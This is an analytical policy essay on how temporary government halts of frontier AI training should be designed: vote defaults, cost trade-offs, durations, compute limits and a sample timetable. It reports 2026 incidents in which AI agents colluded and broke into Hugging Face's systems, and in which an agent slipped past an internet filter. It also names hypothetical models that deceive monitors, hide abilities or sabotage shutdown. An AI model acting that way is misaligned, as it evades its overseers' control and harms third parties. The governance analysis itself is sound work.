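A vote to renew a training halt can fail even though no majority wants the halt to end. Suppose a council of 15 needs nine votes to renew a halt and nine votes to end one. If nine members agree, they get what they want regardless of the default on expiry. The default decides the outcome only when the council splits eight to seven. The default matters more as the threshold rises. If both motions need 12 votes, it decides the outcome for every split from 11–4 to 4–11, which is half of the possible splits.

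A deadlock can also happen under a simple majority rule, because two chambers may pass different texts, as they did over American surveillance powers in 2020. Members also bargain with the default in mind, and one who is happy with it can refuse every compromise, as Russia did over aid to Syria. Drafters should therefore choose a default they would accept if no decision were ever reached.

### The break-even point

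Two mistakes are possible at the deadline. A wrongful lapse lets a dangerous training run resume, at a cost L. A wrongful continuation holds up a safe one, at a cost C. If p is the probability that the run is dangerous, letting the halt lapse costs p × L on average, and continuing it costs (1 − p) × C. Continuing is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

With invented values of C = 1 and L = 20, the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 5 percent. If the danger is more likely than that, the halt should continue. But this result changes a lot under different assumptions.

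| Assumption | C | L | Continue if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Rivals would cause half the harm anyway | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Officials would correct nine in ten wrongful lapses before any harm | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| A wrongful halt lasts ten times as long | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Lapses are correctable and halts are hard to end | 10 | 2 | 83% |

The fourth row is less extreme than it looks. A halt with a 90 percent chance of being renewed at each monthly vote lasts ten months on average, so if one month costs C, the average total cost is 10C.

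The formula is least useful when L is very large. If L is a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance of danger is enough to justify continuing the halt, and no developer could show that its model was safer than that. People who think a mistake could cause human extinction may accept this conclusion, but they are arguing for a permanent ban.

A deadlock is some evidence about p, the probability of danger. If members who have seen the test results are evenly split, it is hard to be confident that p is below 5 percent or above 83 percent. A deadlock is weaker evidence on a council of governments, because some members will be protecting their own companies.

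### An irreversible accident or an indefinite ban

People have disagreed about L and C since the first widely discussed proposal for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, during which they and outside experts would agree on safety protocols. The letter had no rule for what should happen if they failed to agree.

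Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, thought even a six-month pause was a terrible idea. He said it would hold back useful work in education and health care, and that only governments could enforce it. The leading laboratories did not pause.

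By 2026 many developers wanted some way to slow down. The law professor Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called in July for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinating checks as models reached new levels of capability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

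The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further with a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that they don't favor degrowth.

The case for continuing a halt by default rests mainly on how hard a finished model is to control. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files for the largest openly published models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other governments that no copies remained. Barnett classes developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas states that refuse inspections can later accept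 them.

If Barnett is right, officials can correct a wrongful lapse only until the run produces a dangerous model. They would have time to notice a problem and stop the run again if it had three months left, but almost none if it had three days left. The right default may therefore depend on how much of the run is left, which the agency could record on the day it orders the halt.

On the other side, a halt that nobody can end does more harm each month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a laboratory that progresses from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Under one cautious policy, the laboratory spends a year on safety research, then resumes development while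 continuing that research with its spare computing power. The risk falls to 8 percent even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. But customers lose all service for more than two years, and 13 percent of the service's value over five years.

Those figures come from an invented scenario, and someone who doubts the 75 percent will mainly see the loss to customers. Gan states that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If it doesn't improve safety at all, waiting makes things slightly worse, because people keep using the existing models, which also carry some risk.

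A halt also gives rivals who do not stop time to catch up. In the companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted, because it gets most of its early progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. The 12-month estimate applies at the start of a pause. If both countries pause but keep adding computing power, a follower that cheats after 24 months could catch up in 5.74 months, leaving other countries much less time to respond.

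In Gan's main example, a voluntary agreement between the two countries stops being worthwhile for both after 18.9 months. Safety research that both sides can verify extends that period to 25.5 months, while doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. So letting an international halt continue by default may make sense in its first month but much less sense in its twentieth.

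### What developers do while they wait

During a halt on training, a developer can still buy chips, improve its algorithms and plan a larger run. If it does all three, it can make up much of the lost time.

Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The table applies those equations to a halt at the start of the 18-month period, on the assumption that the laboratory keeps buying chips during the halt and returns to full speed afterwards.

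| Length of halt | Time to finish after the halt | Overall delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 3 months | 16.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |

A year's halt therefore delays the most capable model by only about five months, and regulators have less time to react to each new ability. The halt may still be worthwhile if researchers use it well. In Gan's model, moving the idle research computing power into safety work for a year cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent, provided that the laboratory then keeps to its original pace. The risk is 20 percent in a similar case where the pause starts six weeks later and the laboratory resumes with its full share of a much larger stock of chips.

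Better algorithms could add to the jump. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which would be a factor of about 1.3 to 2.8 over a three-month halt.

Researchers disagree about whether this progress would continue during a halt. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need a lot of computing power. In that model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of task that an AI can complete. In one illustration, AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looked at how much computing power past innovations required and concluded that limiting it would probably not slow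 algorithmic progress dramatically. The disagreement matters little for a short halt, because a developer that can still run small experiments will keep learning from them.

A known end date makes the jump larger. A developer that expects to resume on 1 June can have new chips delivered in May and its data and code ready by then. As Finke points out, the date also lets everyone with an interest in the renewal time their lobbying. If a deadlock would end the halt, its opponents need only prevent agreement. An uncertain end date weakens these incentives, but a developer whose model is safe has to keep paying for chips and staff without knowing when it can use them.

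The problem is much bigger in a long international pause. Plan A would let countries keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that if the deal then collapsed, a burst of AI-driven AI research that would otherwise have taken a year would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. It could be over in two weeks in the first case and in less than a day in the second. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use every algorithm that the other parties had judged too dangerous. These projections concern a deal that does not exist, but they show why a lapse after a long pause may be more dangerous than never having paused.

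One proposed remedy, if an international deal breaks down, is to destroy the computing power built since the deal. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold kill switches for its rival's new chips, or the countries could build new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war. Either method would be far too drastic for a 30-day domestic halt, but a regulator could get some of the benefit by sealing any chips that arrive during the halt and releasing them gradually.

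### Orders with no end date

A legislature can also avoid the question by setting no deadline. The most prominent American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sets none, although it covers AI systems already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November it was still before the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

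The sponsors' text of 13 July, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), works as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a serious incident has occurred outside testing. Examples include an AI that sabotages an order to shut it down, hides its abilities from monitors, or unintentionally kills at least ten people.

2. The Secretary can then order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down. The company must preserve the model, and defying the order can cost $20 million a day.

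3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.

4. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the law treats the silence as a refusal.

5. The company can ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

The Secretary must send Congress a report on the order, but Congress does not vote on it. The order has no expiry date and needs no renewal. Treating silence as a refusal is better than leaving the company without an answer, because the company knows within a week that it must go to court. But the bill sets no deadline for the court, so an order could last for months without anyone defending it.

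The 48-hour limit on petitions is a more serious flaw. A company that fixes the problem on the tenth day has missed its only chance to petition, and the bill does not say how an order ends once the danger has passed. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but would not have to respond to evidence of the fix.

The bill would also not normally cover a model still in training, because it applies only to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

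An order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how an open-ended restriction can end. On 12 June, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The US government issued the order under its export control powers and has not published it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The statement mentions no end date. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

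The restriction ended in stages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Government researchers tested the filter. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the export controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the government acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including early access for government testers to future models.

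The order had no deadline but lasted only 18 days, less than many fixed terms. But the case was unusually favourable because the problem was narrow, the company could fix it quickly, and hundreds of millions of customers had lost a product. A halt on an unreleased model would put much less pressure on the government. The lack of a deadline may also have given the government more leverage in negotiating those commitments, since Anthropic could not wait for the order to expire. The fix took about two weeks, which would have been far too late for a petition under the AI Kill Switch Act.

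Other laws are no clearer about how restrictions should end. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what the company must preserve, or when it may resume.

Perez is at least as worried about systems that nobody stops. In the same study, two language models classified 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, roughly 80 percent of them as involving no stop. A legislator could reasonably give priority to creating the power to stop, but rules for resuming need only a few more clauses, and the June order was a chance to learn what they should contain.

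### Resuming in a weaker form

A deadlock could lead to a weaker restriction instead of a full halt or a full restart. Suppose this restriction removes nine tenths of the expected harm from a dangerous run and imposes 40 percent of the cost of a full halt. With C = 1 and L = 20 as before, its average cost is 2p + 0.4(1 − p), which is the lowest of the three options when the probability of danger is between about 2 and 23 percent. If it removes only half of the harm, that range shrinks to between 4 and 6 percent, so a compromise that mainly reassures people is hardly worth adopting.

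Three weaker forms are worth comparing.

The first option is to resume training under a lower compute limit. The simplest limit is the computing power the developer was using when the halt began, which would cancel the advantage of chips bought during the halt. In Gan's model, a laboratory that has waited a year can repeat its original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. The limit would also have to fall to account for algorithms that improved during the halt. According to estimates Barnett cites, after three months a developer could do the same work with 36 to 76 percent of the original computing power. Nobody knows the right figure within that range, and a limit cannot help if the half-trained model is already dangerous.

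The second option is to resume training under inspection. Inspectors could test saved copies of the model at agreed points and stop the run immediately if they found the dangerous ability. This makes a mistaken lapse of the halt easier to correct, which moves the break-even point a long way. But it works only if the tests are reliable and frequent enough, because a model might gain the ability between tests. The inspectors' authority must also continue during the deadlock, unlike that of the UN panel on North Korea.

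If a halt covers several companies, the third option is to let one developer resume at a time. Finke's global AI project would go ahead while everyone else stayed under the limit, and the same idea could work with a single company. Inspectors could concentrate on one run, and developers would not be racing each other. But the chosen company would gain a lead, and the others would suspect favouritism. Drawing lots, as the Roman consuls sometimes did, would address the suspicion, but the lead would still be unfair. The chosen company could share its safety findings with the rest, though it would resist sharing much else.

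For a halt on a single run, a compute limit combined with inspection looks best, since the limit slows the run enough for inspectors to keep up. The agency should specify both in its original order. Otherwise, members who could not agree on whether to renew the halt would have to agree on the terms for relaxing it. The order should also provide that the halt continues if the developer refuses to admit the inspectors, and that the run resumes within the limit if the agency does not send any.

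## How long should a training halt last?

A deadlock is less likely if the test results arrive before the vote. The length of a halt should therefore depend on how long it takes to find out whether the model is dangerous, and on how much can change elsewhere in the meantime. AI companies stopped or delayed some of their own training several times in 2026, and the dates of those halts and delays are a useful guide to both.

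### What a stopped run loses

A developer can resume a halted training run from its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's internal numbers and anything else needed to continue, such as the computers' place in the training data. Developers save checkpoints regularly because chips sometimes fail, and without them a failure could destroy weeks of work. If the developer saves every hour, a sudden halt loses at most an hour of computation. An orderly halt loses almost nothing, because the developer can save first.

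The main costs are delay and idle chips. Suppose a run needs 100 days on 100,000 chips, and an agency halts it on day 40 for 30 days. The run then finishes on day 130. If each chip costs $2 an hour (an assumed price, like the length of the run), the idle time costs

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $2 = $144 million

It would cost $14.4 million on 10,000 chips. Both figures are upper limits for a halt on one model, because the developer can use the chips for other work. If it does so with three quarters of the 100,000 chips, the cost falls to $36 million.

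Fixing the model can add to the cost. If tests show that it began deceiving its monitors around day 30, the developer may have to restart from that day's checkpoint with different training. That would discard ten days of computation, worth another $48 million, and the run would finish on day 140.

Checkpoints also make a halt easier to evade, since anyone with a copy can continue the run in another data centre. The order should therefore cover every saved copy. It should also forbid the developer from deleting them, because evaluators will need to test them.

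Money cannot replace a lost lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A 30-day halt uses up a third of a three-month lead.

### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. Perez recounts that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents.

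According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company responded by immediately stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters on work that involved executing code or using tools with possible internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume, starting with safety research. On 7 August it also concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have a critical level of ability at cyberattacks.

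OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems and red-team them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, with no restart date, until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

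The second pause began with a smaller escape. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming.

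The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, sets out the company's new safeguards. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains these models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Stopping is therefore much faster than restarting. OpenAI's August rules reflect this by giving staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert from the company's monitors is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. That is a sensible default for the first hour, when a mistaken pause does very little harm.

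Anthropic's delay was longer, and no accident prompted it. Lotz reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary.

These companies chose when to stop, wanted to restart, and decided for themselves when they had done enough. A government halt will often involve a developer that disputes the danger and a problem that nobody knows how to fix. Eleven to fourteen days is probably close to the minimum for a halt that deals with a specific fault, and a poor estimate for harder cases.

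### Waiting for the evaluators

Outside investigators need longer than that. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their independent investigation 36 days later, on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. According to Perez, the first public account described a single system straying from its task. The August reports gave a much more worrying account, in which hundreds of agents had organised the attack together.

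If OpenAI's disclosure had started a 30-day halt, legislators would have voted on renewing it six days before the investigators' report was published. They might have seen a draft, and the investigators may have reached their main findings well before publication. But a deadline just before the evidence is available is worse than one a week later, because members must decide whether to renew the halt without it.

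The American government's testing period is about the same length. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Perez notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory approval for developing new models. Thirty days may be enough if the developer cooperates and the model is already finished. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in late June and released it by 9 July, so the check took roughly two weeks. A halted run may need more time, because investigators have to work out what went wrong in training as well as test the result.

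Evaluators could start sooner if they already worked inside the company and knew its systems, because they would not have to spend the first weeks of a halt negotiating access and learning how the training works. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes resident evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, including to a company's training methods. It compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such a team.

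METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company safety policies commonly specify when and how often to evaluate a model, including during training. An agency that halts a run could then compare the worrying result with earlier tests of the same model to help determine when the problem began.

### Ackerman's two-month steps

If the executive uses its full two weeks and each later period lasts 60 days, the votes on Ackerman's schedule fall on days 14, 74, 134 and 194. The table lists the processes those dates need to fit.

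| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days |
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning | 14 days |
| Independent report on the Hugging Face attack | 36 days after disclosure |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 42 days |
| Fastest construction of a frontier data centre | About 4 months |
| American lead over China in AI models | About 7 months |
| Fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre | 12 months |

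(The last three figures are estimates that Finke cites.)

The vote on day 14 comes too early for a full evaluation, so members could judge only whether the first evidence was credible and whether the developer had already fixed the fault. Those questions are still worth asking, since both of OpenAI's pauses would have been over by then.

The next vote, on day 74, could come too late. An investigation as fast as the one into the Hugging Face attack would have finished 38 days earlier. If it cleared the model and the agency still waited for the vote, the extra days would cost about $180 million in idle chips, on the assumptions above. The agency could lift the halt early, but it may prefer to wait if it fears blame.

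Two months is also long by the industry's standards. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by 9 July, and 29 days later it judged that Astra might be dangerous in a new way. Laboratories develop several models at once, so those 29 days did not span a full model generation. But by day 74 of a halt, the developer's rivals could easily have a stronger model, and keeping the halted one frozen would then protect people less.

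The later votes matter more for international competition. A country outside the halt could build a frontier data centre before the vote on day 134. If every American developer stopped and Chinese developers did not, most of the American lead could be gone by day 194. Some members would want to end the halt for that reason, whatever the tests showed.

### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

If a long halt allows smaller training runs under a fixed limit on computing power, the limit will weaken each month as algorithms improve. If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, then after t months a training run at the limit can achieve what would have taken r^(t/12) times as much computing power at the start. The table uses the two ends of the range that Barnett cites.

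| Time since the limit was set | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 7.7 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 60 times |

The limit loses half its strength in about seven and a half months at the slower rate and in two months at the faster rate. A 30-day halt can therefore keep the same limit throughout, but a six-month halt needs a lower one at some point.

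Lowering the limit automatically would be risky, because the two estimates are so far apart. If the law assumed the faster rate and the slower one was correct, then after a year developers could do only a twentieth of what the original limit had allowed. A better rule would require evaluators to measure what developers can achieve under the limit and report the result before each renewal vote. The estimates also describe the whole field. A halted developer can use what others publish, but it will miss some of what it would have learned from its own large runs.

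### Waiting for an event instead of a date

Some proposals depend less on fixed dates. Under a system of capability checkpoints, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough each time their models reached an agreed level of ability. Perez lists coordinated checkpoints among the proposals in Amodei's September essay. OpenAI has suggested something similar, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company wants the first check to examine how well people can monitor a model, but has not decided where to set the threshold or how a developer would pass.

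One measure OpenAI proposes is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and is easy to calculate during training. But developers can't tell from a better score whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and OpenAI would use perplexity only alongside other tests.

The best argument for checkpoints is that the speed of AI development keeps changing. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If that continues, AI will advance much more in two months of 2028 than in two months of 2026. Fixed intervals in a statute would therefore slowly become too lenient, while checkpoints would arrive sooner as progress sped up.

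Checkpoints help developers more in deciding when to stop training than when to resume it. OpenAI's experience shows how much the decision to resume depends on the condition set for it. Closing a known gap and testing the repair took 11 days at most. The condition for resuming the largest run, "more evidence of alignment", had no obvious end, because more evidence is always possible. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally they would produce a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that an equally rigorous case is hard to make for AI, because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour.

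Anthropic is trying a mixture of the two approaches, in which an event starts a wait of fixed length. Lotz reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research to improve the abilities of later ones. The rule is simple and easy to check, but the wait will end after 14 days even if the tests are unfinished, unless the company extends it. A training halt could combine the two approaches differently, with fixed dates for votes and a stated condition that ends the halt sooner.

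Neither approach suits someone who wants more time for alignment research in general. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. He would gain that time by slowing development. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. People who disagree with him and want a long pause should ask for a permanent law or a treaty. An emergency halt on one training run cannot provide two years of research, and renewing it for that purpose would punish one developer for a problem they all share.

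### An illustrative timetable

The timetable below is an example for a halt on a single training run. The reasons in the last column come from the figures above, but the exact days are a matter of judgement.

| Day | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency orders the halt and states what would end it. The developer saves and seals its checkpoints | The run can resume later |
| 14 | Confirmation vote | A narrow fault may already be fixed |
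| 45 | Outside evaluators report | The Hugging Face investigation took 36 days |
| 60 | First renewal vote | Members have two weeks to study the report |
| 105 | Second report, including a review of any compute limit | A fixed limit may have weakened nearly threefold after three months |
| 120 | Second and last renewal vote | Outsiders could have built a data centre |
| 180 | The halt ends unless the legislature has passed an ordinary law | A longer halt could use up the American lead |

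The halt ends as soon as the evaluators certify that the developer has met the stated conditions, even if the next of these dates has not arrived. If a vote produces no decision, the run resumes under a compute limit and inspection.

The 100-day run from the earlier example would finish by day 114 if the developer fixed the fault before the first vote. It would finish on day 160 if members ended the halt at the first renewal, and on day 280 if the halt lasted as long as the cap allows. In that last case, the idle chips could cost $864 million, a strong reason to let the developer use them for other work.

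The timetable's dates were taken from the events of 2026, so its fit with them is unsurprising. The June order to Anthropic, which restricted access rather than training, is a better test. The confirmation vote would have fallen on 26 June, the day the government began to relax that order. Officials would therefore have had to defend the remaining restrictions just as they were becoming hard to justify.

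Governments would find these dates hard to meet under a treaty. Finke's four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement is already shorter than roughly 70 percent of the notice periods in a survey of 86 international agreements. A council of states might need standing representatives with authority to vote within two weeks, because ministers might not meet in time.

The date of the first report is the most likely to need changing. Evaluators who already work inside the company might finish in three weeks, but they might need three months if the model can recognise tests and hide its abilities. A statute could fix the first vote and the 180-day cap, and let the confirming body set the report date for each halt on the evaluators' advice. The first renewal vote would follow two weeks after the report, so that members would not have to vote before seeing the results or leave the chips idle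 for a month afterwards.
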